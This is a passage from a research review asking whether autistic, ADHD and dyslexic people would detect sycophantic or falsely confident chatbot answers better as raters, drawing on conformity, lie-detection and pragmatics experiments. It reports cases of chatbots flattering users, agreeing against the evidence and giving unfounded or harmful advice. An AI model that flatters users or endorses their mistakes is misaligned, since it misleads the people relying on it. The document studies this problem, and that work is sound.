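In that study, 16 of the risk codes concern masking and another 16 concern conflict with a sense of justice. Posters in the second group objected to AI's environmental impact, to plagiarism and to the loss of creative work, and some had stopped using ChatGPT. Because these objections are to the technology itself, they are little guide to which faults a person notices in its answers. They could still affect who joins a rating pool, since people who refuse to use chatbots on principle are unlikely to apply for a job rating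 them.

### ADHD and dyslexic users

A Reddit user with ADHD called ChatGPT's outputs "very neurotypical", a complaint easily mistaken for an autistic one. The user said the answers did not capture how they thought, and they needed many rounds of prompting to get something usable. Another user with ADHD blamed training on the internet, which reflects the majority's way of thinking. Dyslexic users hardly raised the point. Their main difficulty was with text itself, and one remarked that a person who reads slowly still has to read whatever ChatGPT writes. A long answer might therefore burden a dyslexic rater regardless of its content, though nobody has tested how that affects ratings. The table shows Carik and colleagues' figures as shares of everything they categorised for each condition.

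| Complaint or concern | Autism | ADHD | Dyslexia | Social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers too neurotypical | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard to write a prompt that works | 2.3% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Output lacks the user's own voice | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Too dependent on text | 0.7% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| False information | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

With about 400 items per condition, 1.3% is around five posts or comments, so the gap between autistic and ADHD users in the first row is far too small to interpret. The dyslexic users' trouble with text is a clearer difference, and it is unsurprising.

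### Where users and practitioners disagreed

In an early study, *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), autistic users and a professional disagreed about a chatbot's advice. Eleven autistic people asked about social difficulties at work, using a chatbot based on GPT-4 and an apparent second chatbot that was really a person typing. Nine preferred GPT-4 and wanted to keep using it. A counsellor and job coach who works with neurodivergent people then reviewed the answers and thought GPT-4 made unfounded assumptions, often treated the user as neurotypical, and gave some advice that could do harm.

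Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* (2024) describes a participant who asked the chatbot how to make friends. It suggested walking up to people and starting a conversation. Andrew Begel, one of the researchers, pointed out that an autistic person usually doesn't feel comfortable doing that.

The participants were comparing GPT-4 with one particular stranger, and they could prefer it overall without agreeing with every suggestion, so their preference isn't clear evidence that they missed a fault that an expert caught. They also valued being able to ask questions without fear of reprisal, which the coach didn't need to worry about. According to Wohn and colleagues, some of Jang and colleagues' participants did notice the chatbot jumping to wrong conclusions about them. Nobody followed up to see whether the advice worked. GPT-4 is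 long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early case in which users and an expert judged a chatbot differently.

In the self-talk study, Carik and colleagues asked participants what they would type to a chatbot and collected 128 prompts. They ran the prompts through ChatGPT and Claude and showed a selection of the replies to three practitioners, two of them therapists. The participants never saw the replies, so the study shows a disagreement between what autistic people said they wanted and what practitioners thought of the replies.

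Participants rated a list of suggestions the most useful of the conversation formats offered, at 3.08 out of 5. All three practitioners, however, criticised the replies for long lists and jargon, and two said that so many choices could overwhelm someone in distress. Both views could be right, since a person may like a list when filling in a survey but find it too much in a crisis.

All three also found the replies vague and warned that many autistic people take language literally. The occupational therapist gave "a way out" as an example of a phrase that could mean many things. But the participant whose prompt led to that discussion had used the same phrase, writing "I don't see a way out of my problems." This shows the risk of letting a professional guess what autistic raters would object to when it is possible to ask them, although one person's use of an idiom doesn't prove that other autistic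 readers would follow it.

On other points, the practitioners had knowledge that users could not be expected to have. One recognised "gradual exposure" as a standard treatment for anxiety and warned that it can backfire without a therapist's help. An autistic user might read that advice closely and find it clear and direct, but be unable to tell that it was risky, because recognising the risk takes clinical training, whatever the reader's neurotype.

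### Why complaints can't be compared

How often autistic and non-autistic users complain about chatbots depends not only on how well they notice faults, but also on how many faulty answers they receive, how much they mind and whether they post about it. Even a reliable count of complaints would therefore not show which group was better at noticing faults. Suppose that two groups each notice one flattering answer in ten and always complain when they do. If members of one group each receive 50 flattering answers a month and members of the other receive 10, those in the first group will complain five times as often about flattery despite being no better at noticing it.

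Autistic users and users with ADHD probably differ in their exposure to chatbot failures. In the Reddit study, interpersonal communication made up 34.67% of the autism items and 6.67% of the ADHD items. A chatbot has more chances to side with someone who often asks whether they handled an argument well than with someone who asks it to break a task into steps.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of posters probably consists of autistic people who are verbally fluent and comfortable with technology. They could not verify that the posters were autistic, or even that they had written their posts without AI. Paid raters may also be fluent and comfortable with technology, but they have to judge every answer they are given, while posters choose to write about the ones that annoyed them.

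The most serious gap is that people don't post about faults they missed. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problem-solving tasks with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. One participant did worse with the highly sycophantic version and thought this was because they had asked irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternative ideas because their questions weren't open-ended enough. Neither would have had any reason to complain about flattery, although both knew chatbots could be sycophantic. When the researchers asked about chatbots in everyday life, both described ones that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing.

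To count the faults that raters miss, researchers have to plant known faults in model answers and show the same answers to people of different neurotypes. Wohn and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still lacked a large dataset of how autistic and neurotypical people evaluate model responses, and no controlled comparison appears to have followed.

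## Experiments on flattery and social pressure

Without a direct comparison, the case for autistic raters rests partly on the claim that autistic people care less about social approval. If they do, praise should sway them less, and they should notice when a model flatters them. Hartman and Hartman (2024), in *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace*, treat this premise as established, writing that autistic people are less susceptible to social influence, while other people are easily swayed by those around them.

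Psychologists have tested responses to social pressure several times, usually by showing people other people's answers and recording whether they change their own. The results are mixed, and even a clear result would be hard to apply to chatbots, because the pressure in these experiments comes from people who disagree with the participant, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with its user. Someone who never changes their mind would resist a mistaken majority but could still be misled by a chatbot that endorses their mistakes.

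### T-shirts and dots

In *Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism*, Kobayashi, Makino and colleagues (2026) tested 30 autistic and 30 neurotypical adults in Japan, matched on age, gender and IQ. A psychiatrist had confirmed the autism diagnoses. Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming: the wish to be accepted (normative influence) and the wish to be right (informational influence). The researchers designed one task for each.

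In the first task, participants rated how much they liked 100 T-shirt designs on a ten-point scale. After each rating, they saw what was supposedly the average rating from earlier participants. The researchers had actually set this number to match the participant's own rating about a fifth of the time and to differ from it by up to three points in either direction otherwise. After a break, participants unexpectedly had to rate the same T-shirts again without seeing anyone else's opinion. There is no correct opinion of a T-shirt, so any shift towards the group should mostly reflect a wish to fit in.

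In the second task, participants saw between 41 and 90 dots for half a second and estimated how many there were. They then saw a number presented as other people's average estimate and could revise their own. That number was random but within 20 of the true count, so it was wrong by about 10 dots on average but still useful. The researchers promised a bonus for accurate final estimates.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions based on the theory that autistic people have a weaker drive to gain acceptance. They predicted that autistic participants would conform less than neurotypical ones on the T-shirts and about as much on the dots, but both predictions failed.

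The researchers measured conformity with a regression:

change in answer = a + b × (group's answer − own first answer) + c × own first answer

The last term allows for extreme first answers drifting back towards the middle. Conformity is b, the number of standard deviations an answer moved for each standard deviation of disagreement with the group. On the T-shirts, it was 0.11 for neurotypical participants and 0.02 lower for autistic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the dots, it was 0.50 for neurotypical participants and 0.34 for autistic ones.

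Nine autistic participants never revised an estimate in 100 trials, compared with one neurotypical participant. Those nine account for the difference between the groups, which shrank to 0.01 when the researchers excluded them. If nine people out of 30 have a conformity of zero and the other 21 match the neurotypical figure of 0.50, the average is 0.35, almost exactly what the researchers found.

Ignoring the other estimates made these nine people less accurate and lost them money. In both groups, participants who moved further towards the group's answer ended up closer to the true count. The autistic group's first estimates were also less accurate on average, so its members had more to gain from using other people's estimates.

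It is unclear why the nine never changed their estimates. Their first estimates were about as good as other participants', which suggests that they understood the task, and they did not score higher on the AQ than the other autistic participants. They were not simply rigid either, since their T-shirt ratings were no more consistent than anyone else's. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that they may have trusted their own estimates too much, but the experiment did not measure confidence. Alternatively, an immediate invitation to change an answer may have felt like pressure and provoked resistance. The researchers identified the subgroup only after seeing the data, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases plans on it.

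Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the equal conformity on T-shirts may reflect masking, with autistic participants matching the majority outwardly while keeping their own opinion. Deliberate masking seems unlikely, since participants didn't expect the second round and couldn't see the group's ratings during it, so the researchers propose that masking can become automatic. Their data can't distinguish automatic masking from a sincere change of taste, and a company collecting ratings couldn't tell the two apart either.

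### The older experiments

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line, after his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with them about a third of the time. Bowler and Worley repeated the experiment in 1994 with eight autistic adults. Four of them never conformed, compared with at most one person in the control groups (Kobayashi and colleagues give two slightly different counts).

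Later researchers have summarised that study in conflicting ways. *Social conformity and autism spectrum disorder* (Yafai, Verrier and Reidy, 2013) says that the autistic adults conformed less, while *Social Conformity in Autism* (Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues, 2018) says that the groups conformed to a similar extent. With only eight autistic participants, a difference that looks large can easily fall short of statistical significance, so the study is weak support for either summary.

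Yafai and colleagues' own experiment is the best evidence that autistic people conform less. It tested 15 autistic and 15 typically developing children, aged 6 to 11, using cartoon giraffes, snakes and ladders of different lengths. An experimenter told each child which picture "most people" thought matched another one, and this answer was wrong on 12 of the 18 trials. Typically developing children followed the wrong answer 4.67 times on average, and autistic children 0.80 times. Both groups did equally well when the majority was right, so the autistic children had not misunderstood the task or set out to contradict everyone.

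Lazzaro and colleagues found no such difference in adults. Their 22 autistic and 22 neurotypical participants studied a list of words and then said which words in a longer list they had seen. In a second test, they first saw the answers of four other participants or of four computer programs supposedly about as accurate as an average person. On the key trials, all four answers were false and the participant had previously answered correctly. On some other trials, participants saw no answers, which showed how often they made mistakes without pressure.

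| Share of previously correct answers that became wrong | Autistic adults | Neurotypical adults |
|---|---|---|
| After four people's wrong answers | 66.3% | 58.9% |
| No answers shown (same block) | 30.0% | 23.6% |
| After four programs' wrong answers | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| No answers shown (same block) | 31.4% | 23.6% |

Beyond participants' ordinary errors, other people's answers added 36 percentage points of error in the autistic group and 35 in the neurotypical group. Computer programs' answers added 19 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Both groups therefore trusted people more than computers, though computers misled them too. Nobody had used a modern chatbot in 2018, and people may now give more weight to a machine's answer.

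The researchers then admitted that the answers had been random and tested everyone again. Autistic participants still gave the false answer on 28.1% of the trials where people had misled them, and neurotypical participants did so on 27.0%. Some of this was ordinary forgetting, but the pressure had also changed memories in both groups.

Lazzaro and colleagues excluded eight neurotypical participants who seemed to have guessed that the group's answers were fake, but no autistic participants for that reason. The study was not designed to test who would see through the deception, and the neurotypical participants, who came from a university's volunteer pool, may have known more about psychologists' tricks. In Yafai and colleagues' study, seven typically developing children and four autistic children said they had been aware of the deception. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them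 that autistic participants were quicker to suspect a set-up.

Preferences about money appear to be as open to influence as memory. In *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) had people choose between a small sum now and a larger one later, then learn to predict the choices of a more patient or more impulsive person. Twelve autistic adults and 12 matched neurotypical adults shifted their own choices towards the other person's to a similar degree, but with such a small sample the test could rule out only fairly large differences between the groups. In a larger neurotypical sample, people who doubted that the other person was real shifted as much as those who believed it, so knowing that the influence is artificial may not protect people much.

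Adults and children may really differ, perhaps because autistic people learn to conform as they grow up. Lazzaro and colleagues and Kobayashi and colleagues both raise this possibility, but none of these studies followed the same people over time. The tasks also differ, because a child can see that the giraffes don't match, while an adult trying to remember a word has reason to listen to others.

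### Giving flattery and recognising it

Only one of these experiments is directly about flattery. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management*, Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé (2012) asked 18 autistic and 18 typically developing boys, aged 12 to 15, to rate ten drawings from 1 to 7. A second experimenter then asked them to rate two of the drawings again, and exclaimed that one of the two was her own.

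The typically developing boys raised their rating of her drawing by 1.00 point on average. The autistic boys raised theirs by 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Neither group changed its ratings of the other drawing much. The two groups' original ratings had been similar, so the autistic boys were not harsher critics in general. Boys who reported less enjoyment of social situations also tended to flatter less.

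Individual autistic boys varied widely around the average of 0.11, changing their ratings in front of the artist by anything from three points down to three points up. No typically developing boy lowered his rating. The variation among the autistic boys doesn't quite fit the steady honesty that people sometimes read into the result.

The experiment also tested whether boys would give flattery, not whether they would recognise it. A boy who sees no reason to praise a stranger's drawing might still believe a stranger who praises his. He might even be easier to fool, if he assumes that other people also say what they think. Or he might find unearned praise odd because he would not offer it himself. The data do not favour either possibility. The result also does not show that autistic adults are unusually truthful. In Bagnall, Russell and colleagues' *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday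 situations* (2023), autistic and non-autistic adults reported a similar inclination to lie.

Recognising flattery doesn't necessarily stop it from working either. *Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023) cites a marketing study in which flattery persuaded people who could tell it was insincere, and an experiment in which a computer's flattery made people about as willing to continue a task as sincere praise did.

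Their own experiment shows how researchers could study recognition. Thirty-four students searched for a letter on a screen while cartoon faces commented on their performance. One face told them "Excellent! Nice" after every correct answer. Another said this only after fast correct answers, and added "But slow" after slower ones. The students learned which face was which, and a brain area associated with reward responded more to the face whose praise depended on their performance. The study had no autistic group. No experiment appears to have compared how well autistic and non-autistic adults tell sincere praise from flattery.

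### Detecting lies

Researchers have compared the two groups on detecting lies, which is closer to a rater's task than conformity is, but still only loosely similar. A rater judging a sycophantic answer has only the text, without the face, voice or possible nervousness of a liar on video, and the text may contain no false statement.

In *Can you spot a liar?* (2018), Williams, Nicholson and colleagues showed 27 autistic and 27 matched neurotypical adults 20 clips of students denying that they had cheated in an experiment. Half were lying. The researchers had chosen half the clips because the speakers were easy to read. When an interviewer asked one liar if he was telling the truth, he said "no" before correcting himself.

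On a measure where zero means guessing, autistic participants scored 0.46 on the easy clips and neurotypical participants scored 0.72. Neither group could judge the hard clips. Both groups leaned towards believing people to about the same extent, so they differed in how well they told lies from truths, not in how willing they were to accuse. The same researchers tested 216 students without an autism diagnosis and found that those with higher AQ scores also tended to do worse on the easy clips.

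Dando, Buchanan and Maras (2026), in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, ran a much larger study with a simpler task. Each of 201 autistic and 193 non-autistic adults watched one video interview with a woman who had witnessed an argument and was either truthful or lying about it. Autistic participants believed 68% of the truth-tellers and 74% of the liars. Non-autistic participants believed 70% and 56%. (Each percentage is a share of viewers, since there were only two truthful videos and two deceptive ones.)

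Dando and colleagues suggest that autistic observers may be more inclined to call a statement true. That tendency alone would also have made them believe truth-tellers more often than non-autistic observers did, but the two groups hardly differed in how often they believed truth-tellers. The figures look more like difficulty telling truthful interviews from deceptive ones, which the non-autistic participants weren't good at either.

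The liars gave about half as much information as the truth-tellers, and both groups of participants rated the deceptive accounts about two points less detailed on a ten-point scale. Autistic participants therefore perceived one of the most useful clues about as well as the others. Apparently they either didn't interpret it as a sign of lying or gave more weight to something else. Many described a conflict between the woman's words and her body language, but fidgeting and crossed arms are poor evidence of lying. A rater reading text would not be distracted by body language.

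Dando and colleagues did not verify the diagnoses, and the statistical evidence for the group difference in judging liars was modest. Because that result is based on only two liars, it may be specific to those two women. Autistic participants were more confident in their verdicts (6.6 out of 10, compared with 5.3), so asking raters how sure they were would not have identified the better judges.

*Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues, 2020) reports a different result from a computerised game in which autistic and non-autistic adults tried to deceive an opponent and to detect deception. Autistic players detected deception as often as the others, and more often in complex cases, but they were slower. The researchers suspect that the autistic players relied on conscious, effortful reasoning.

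A 2024 review, *The Brunswik Lens Model*, argues that people consider whether someone is lying only once they become suspicious, and that autistic adults who have trouble inferring other people's intentions may become suspicious less often. It adds that not all autistic adults have this trouble, and that some may detect lies as well as neurotypical adults, or better. The argument is plausible for everyday life, but it can't explain the results of the two video studies, which asked participants outright whether the speaker was lying. A better explanation may be that a game lets players learn over repeated rounds. Raters also see the same kind of flattery repeatedly, but they seldom find out whether they judged it correctly.

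### Speaking up at work

Hartman and Hartman studied the last of the four steps, reporting. They gave 33 autistic and 34 non-autistic employees four short workplace scenarios. Each scenario involved an ethical problem or an inefficiency, with between one and ten other people present. Participants rated how likely they would be to act and how much the other people would influence them.

The study's main new measure was moral disengagement, the habit of excusing bad behaviour with thoughts such as "everyone does it". Autistic employees scored 1.4 out of 5 and non-autistic employees 1.9. People who scored higher said they were less likely to act, and this relationship was about equally strong in both groups.

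Hartman and Hartman base their claim that autistic employees are more likely to speak up on an earlier bystander study, which introduced the same kind of scenarios. They report that autistic employees in that study were more likely to say or do something about a problem, and less likely to be wrong about whether other people's presence had influenced them. The second finding is about self-knowledge and doesn't show that others influenced them less. In the 2024 study, autistic employees with higher moral disengagement scores reported more influence from others, so they were not immune to it.

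The groups in the 2024 study also differed in age and sex. The autistic employees were 36 years old on average and 70% were women, while the others were 22 or 23 on average and 47% were women. A 36-year-old may feel safer challenging a manager than a 22-year-old. The researchers checked for effects of age and sex, but statistical checks can't fully separate those effects from neurotype when the groups are this small and this different. Participants also only predicted what they would do, so they didn't face the risk of losing a job that can come with a real complaint.

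The scenarios also described the problem to the participants, who did not have to find it, so the study did not test perception.

### Predictions for a rater

Suppose a rater reads the reply that praises the café plan without mentioning that the rent exceeds the takings. The rater faces hardly any social pressure, because they work alone, the praise is for somebody else, and they will never meet the people who built the model. An autistic rater's greater resistance to such pressure would therefore make little difference. Going by the conformity experiments, both groups should give similar ratings.

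Raters come under social pressure if the company shows them each other's scores. A rater who has given the reply 2 out of 5 might see an average of 4 and a button for changing their answer. The dot-counting results predict that most autistic raters would change their scores as much as neurotypical ones, and that perhaps three in ten would never change theirs. Those raters would keep a correct objection that the others gave up, but they would also keep a mistaken 4 after everyone else had spotted the missing £500. Lazzaro and colleagues' results predict no difference between the groups. Yafai and colleagues' results predict a large one, since comparing two sums of money is about as easy as comparing two giraffes. However, paid raters are adults, so the adult studies deserve more weight.

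A company's testers may have to criticise a model in front of the colleagues who trained it, as the boys had to judge a drawing in front of the artist. If the result with teenagers holds for adults, autistic testers would inflate their ratings less on average than non-autistic testers, though individuals could vary widely.

The predictions conflict most over whether a rater would recognise the flattery. Based on the video studies, autistic raters would accept more insincere answers than non-autistic raters. The deception game results suggest instead that they would catch at least as many insincere answers as non-autistic raters but take longer, so they would earn less per hour if paid per item.

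The two tendencies also conflict when a person asks the model about their own café. Caring little for approval should make them less charmed by the compliments, but sticking to a first judgement, as the nine participants did, may make them glad to have a model confirm it. The second tendency may matter more. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were about as persuasive without a warm tone, so a user could dislike the compliments and still become more confident in a bad plan.

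A difference in reporting could hide a difference in detection. If autistic raters noticed 40 out of 100 flattering answers and reported 75% of them, while non-autistic raters noticed 50 and reported 60%, both groups would file 30 complaints. The company would then conclude that neurotype made no difference.

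## Experiments on hedging, confidence and reasoning

Experiments on flattery and conformity reveal little about who would notice a model confidently giving a wrong date, because that error doesn't flatter anyone. To catch it, a reader has to judge how certain the wording sounds and whether that certainty is justified. Researchers have compared autistic and non-autistic people on tasks related to both judgements, though seldom with written text and apparently never with a chatbot's answers.

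### Hearing "some" as "not all"

If a teacher says that some students passed an exam, most people conclude that others failed. The sentence would still be true if everyone had passed, but listeners assume that the teacher would then have said "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. Longo, Falzone and Pagliarini (2026), in *Scalar implicature comprehension across neurodevelopmental profiles*, describe it as strengthening a weak term into a more informative one. Hedges work similarly. A writer who calls something "possible" usually implies that it isn't certain, and a reader who took the word literally would miss that implication.

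In *Pragmatic Inferences in High-Functioning Adults with Autism and Asperger Syndrome*, Pijnacker, Hagoort and colleagues (2008) expected autistic adults to be more literal. They showed 28 autistic and 28 matched non-autistic adults written sentences such as "Some sparrows are birds" and asked whether each was true. The sparrow sentence is logically true, but it is false if "some" means "not all". Autistic participants rejected such sentences 76% of the time and non-autistic participants 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups also responded almost identically to sentences with "or", such as "Zebras have black or white stripes".

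The autistic group's average combined two subgroups that responded differently. At the time, clinicians diagnosed Asperger syndrome separately from autistic disorder, mainly based on early language development. The 17 participants with Asperger syndrome drew the "not all" inference more often than the non-autistic group, while the 11 with autistic disorder drew it less often than those with Asperger syndrome. The subgroups were small and differed in verbal IQ, which may explain the result.

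A true-or-false question may also be a poor test, because people can reject an odd sentence without drawing the inference. In *Some (but not all) Pragmatic Inferences are Difficult for Autistic Children*, Petit, Geoffray Cassar and Baltazar (2025) therefore had children act on instructions. A tablet showed five plates, all holding fruit, and a voice asked for some of the plates to have fruit. A child who understood "some" as "not all" would clear at least one plate. The 23 autistic children did worse on this task than the 237 typically developing children, though they understood new metaphors about as well. This result is a reason to trust the earlier null findings less, although adults may differ.

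Results can also depend on which answers participants are offered. In *The Understanding of Scalar Implicatures in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Schaeken, Van Haeren and Bambini, 2018), children could say they agreed "a bit" with an underinformative sentence. Typically developing children mostly chose this middle option, while autistic children were more likely to reject the sentence completely. If the only options had been "agree" and "disagree", the groups might have looked alike.

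Good readers also consider what the speaker knows. A teacher who has marked half the exams and says that some students passed isn't implying that anyone failed, because the teacher doesn't know yet. Hochstein, Bale and Barner, in *Scalar implicature in absence of epistemic reasoning?*, found that autistic adolescents inferred "not all" from "some" as often as neurotypical adults, but also did so when the speaker's knowledge didn't justify it. This inference could mislead chatbot users. If a model writes that "some studies found a benefit" because it has information on only a few, a reader could wrongly conclude that the other studies found none.

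### Words of probability and tone of voice

No experiment appears to have compared how autistic and non-autistic adults interpret "likely", "possible" or "may" in written text. The closest evidence is about which words people choose. In *Bespoke Probabilistic Modelling Reveals Subtle Effects of Autism on Pragmatic Optimisation*, Van Tiel, Franke and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier study, in which neurotypical people saw urns of coloured marbles and put the chance of drawing a red one into words. Participants with low AQ scores chose informative expressions more often than those with high scores. Nobody in the study was autistic, so it is only weak evidence about autistic people.

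The 2026 study did include autistic people, but it tested words of quantity instead of probability. The researchers showed 34 autistic and 33 neurotypical French speakers pictures of 100 red and black circles. Participants completed the phrase "— are red" without using numbers. The researchers then modelled each person's choice of words:

chance of choosing a word ∝ how readily it comes to mind × (chance that a literal listener guesses the right number)^λ

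The exponent λ measures how strongly people favour informative words. Suppose there are ten circles, all red. A listener who hears "all" knows how many are red. "Almost all", if it means at least eight, leaves three possibilities and a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. "Most", meaning at least six, gives one in five, and "some" gives one in ten. If the words come to mind equally easily, a speaker with a λ of zero picks each of these four true descriptions a quarter of the time. A higher λ shifts the choice towards "all".

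Van Tiel and colleagues estimated λ at 1.88 for autistic participants and 2.33 for neurotypical ones. The difference is small: in the ten-circle example, autistic participants would say "all" 84% of the time and neurotypical participants 90%. The two groups also used the same words for much the same numbers of circles. Autistic participants did prefer "about half" where neurotypical participants preferred "half", which doesn't suggest a general dislike of approximate language. The autistic group was about 12 years older on average and had higher IQ scores, which confounds the comparison.

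A few researchers have directly studied how people judge confidence, but in speech. In *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues (2024) varied a synthetic voice's pauses, intonation and hesitations to make it sound more or less unsure. They asked 28 autistic and 28 neurotypical adults to rate how uncertain the answers sounded in a conversation between a person and a machine. Both groups reliably distinguished the different levels. The autistic group rated the voice as slightly less uncertain, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the ratings across all three cues.

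That result might apply to voice assistants, but it is little help with written answers, which usually lack these cues. A group that found hesitation harder to hear could be just as good as other people at recognizing uncertainty in a written "I am not sure".

### Confidence about implied meanings

When someone answers a question without saying yes or no, the listener has to decide how sure to be about what they mean. In an earlier study, Wilson and Bishop found that autistic adults were about six times as likely as non-autistic adults to say "don't know" instead of giving the correct interpretation. When the researchers removed the "don't know" button, autistic participants usually got those items right. Many had apparently understood the implication but weren't confident enough to commit to it.

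If that were a general trait, it could make autistic raters more cautious about a model's claims. Wilson and Bishop (2022), in *Stage 2 registered report*, tested the idea on 102 autistic adults and 109 adults with no neurodevelopmental diagnosis. Participants watched short exchanges. In one, a character asked "Did you hear what the police said?" and another replied "There were lots of trains going past." Participants then judged whether the second character had heard, choosing "yes", "maybe yes", "maybe no" or "no". The researchers predicted that autistic participants would be much less confident but only slightly less accurate.

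They were wrong. On average, autistic participants interpreted 35.8 of the 40 indirect replies correctly and the control group 37.3. Autistic participants gave a plain "yes" or "no" to 18.7 replies and the control group to 22.8. Relative to the spread of scores, the two differences were about equally large, with no sign of a loss of confidence beyond the difference in accuracy. Both groups often answered "maybe", which is reasonable because indirect replies are often ambiguous. The sixfold difference in the earlier study therefore seems to have depended heavily on the "don't know" button.

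The same test included 16 replies that were closer to a chatbot's hedges, such as "Mmm, yes maybe, I think we're near." The correct answer there was "maybe yes", so participants had to recognise stated uncertainty. Wilson and Bishop used these items mainly as a check and did not report how the groups compared on them. Their data are public, so another researcher may be able to make that comparison.

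Autistic participants also scored higher on a questionnaire about discomfort with uncertainty, averaging 33 on a scale from 12 to 60, compared with 22 for the control group. Across the whole sample, people who scored higher tended to be less confident and less accurate about implied meanings, but the correlations were only about 0.25.

### Judging one's own accuracy

Another reason to expect autistic raters to resist false confidence is that they may be less overconfident themselves. Hartman and colleagues tested this in their study of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at something to overestimate how well they did. They gave 53 autistic and 47 non-autistic adults, most of them employed, six questions with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say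 the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering, participants estimated how many questions they had got right and how they ranked against other people.

Autistic participants overestimated their scores by 0.75 questions on average, and non-autistic participants by 1.85. More than half of that gap arose because the autistic group answered more questions correctly (3.4 versus 2.7), although this difference in scores could be due to chance. Among people in the same score band, autistic participants still gave lower estimates overall.

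It is less clear that the Dunning–Kruger effect itself was smaller in the autistic group. The effect is how much more low scorers overestimate themselves than high scorers do, which was 3.42 questions in the non-autistic group and 2.95 in the autistic group. The statistical test found no reliable difference between the groups. Autistic participants seem to have rated themselves lower at every level of performance, which made low scorers more accurate but led high scorers to underestimate their rank by more.

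The researchers suggest that autistic participants were better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Their method can't show that, because each person gave one total instead of a confidence rating for each question. The comparison was also flawed, as the researchers did not match the groups on cognitive ability. The non-autistic group was six and a half years older on average and included relatives of autistic people and staff of autism organisations.

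Even a perfect result would concern a different skill from the one a rater needs. People who estimate their own score can remember how hard a question felt and whether they guessed, but a rater must judge a model's answer from its wording and whatever they know about the subject. A rater who is modest about their own knowledge may check a confident answer more carefully, or may assume that the model is more likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues found that unselected readers usually adopted the model's answer on multiple-choice questions. Greater self-doubt could strengthen that habit and make raters worse at noticing errors.

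Low confidence in one task does not predict low confidence in another. In Dando and colleagues' lie-detection study, autistic participants were more confident in their verdicts than non-autistic participants, even though they were worse at spotting the liars.

### The claim of "enhanced rationality"

Some psychologists make the broader claim that autistic people reason with less bias. A 2021 review by Rozenkrantz and colleagues called this "enhanced rationality". Hartman and Hartman list ten kinds of supporting evidence, and the later Dunning–Kruger paper extends the list to twelve.

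In one of the best-known findings, De Martino and colleagues reported in 2008 that autistic adults were less prone to framing effects, in which people's choices depend on how the same outcome is described. For example, keeping £20 out of £50 sounds better than losing £30 of it, though the result is identical. A rater with this advantage might respond the same way to "right nine times out of ten" and "wrong one time in ten". Other studies on the lists report that autistic people are less inclined to keep putting money into something because they have already spent money on it, and that they reason more deliberately and rely less on intuition.

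Some items on the lists are not clearly advantages. Both lists include evidence that autistic people give less weight to a person's intentions in moral judgements and more to bad outcomes. Moran and colleagues, who produced some of that evidence, called this an impairment in their paper's title. It is hard to see why discounting whether someone meant to cause harm should count as rational. Both lists also include reduced susceptibility to social influence, although the conformity experiments with adults mostly did not find it.

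The evidence on deliberate reasoning is mixed too. Some studies using questions like the bat-and-ball problem found that autistic people gave fewer intuitive wrong answers. Hartman and colleagues also found this, with 1.7 such answers against 2.5. But they acknowledge that other researchers, including Taylor, Livingston and colleagues, found no relationship between autism and performance on these questions, particularly after allowing for cognitive ability. This objection is serious because scores on the test correlate at about 0.4 with measures of cognitive ability. If the autistic volunteers in a study have higher cognitive ability than the comparison group, they will look more deliberate even if autism has no effect.

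The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. Bastan, Beck and Surtees titled their 2025 paper *Autistic People Differ From Non-Autistic People Subjectively, but Not Objectively in Their Reasoning*. Autistic people in such studies may describe themselves as careful, analytical thinkers without solving more problems than non-autistic people. A company that recruited raters by asking how analytical they were could therefore select people for how they see themselves. Asking applicants to find known errors in sample answers would be a better test.

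Other work has found small signs of more careful reasoning among autistic people. Van Tiel and colleagues asked 13 autistic and 12 neurotypical adults which conclusions followed from sentences containing words such as "few" and "hardly any". The autistic participants' answers fitted the expected logic more closely. The researchers warn against treating this as superior logical ability, and doing so would be unwise with only 25 participants.

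This evidence doesn't justify assuming that an autistic rater will be more rational than a non-autistic one. It also doesn't rule out an advantage on particular tasks, such as checking whether a model's conclusion follows from its own figures.

### ADHD and dyslexia

These studies provide little evidence about ADHD, partly because researchers tried to keep it out of their samples. Pijnacker and colleagues excluded people with ADHD, and Petit and colleagues excluded children with attention disorders. Wilson and Bishop allowed ADHD in the autistic group, where 19 of the 102 participants had it, but not in the control group. ADHD could therefore have contributed to the differences they found, and they did not analyse it separately.

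A rater's job also requires sustained attention, which short experiments don't measure. Someone may catch every error in the first half-hour and miss many in the fourth hour. To find out whether ADHD affects this, researchers would have to plant errors throughout a long session and compare early and late detection, because a single score for the whole session could hide the difference.

Wilson and Bishop's experiment offers some evidence on dyslexia, because it included 49 people who reported reading difficulties, 25 of whom said they were dyslexic. This group understood implied meanings about as well as the control group but was slightly worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical, scoring 41.7 out of 50 against 43.3. A typical ungrammatical sentence was "I went out after I have eaten dinner." Its members were about as confident as the controls, so they did not seem to know that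 they were missing more errors.

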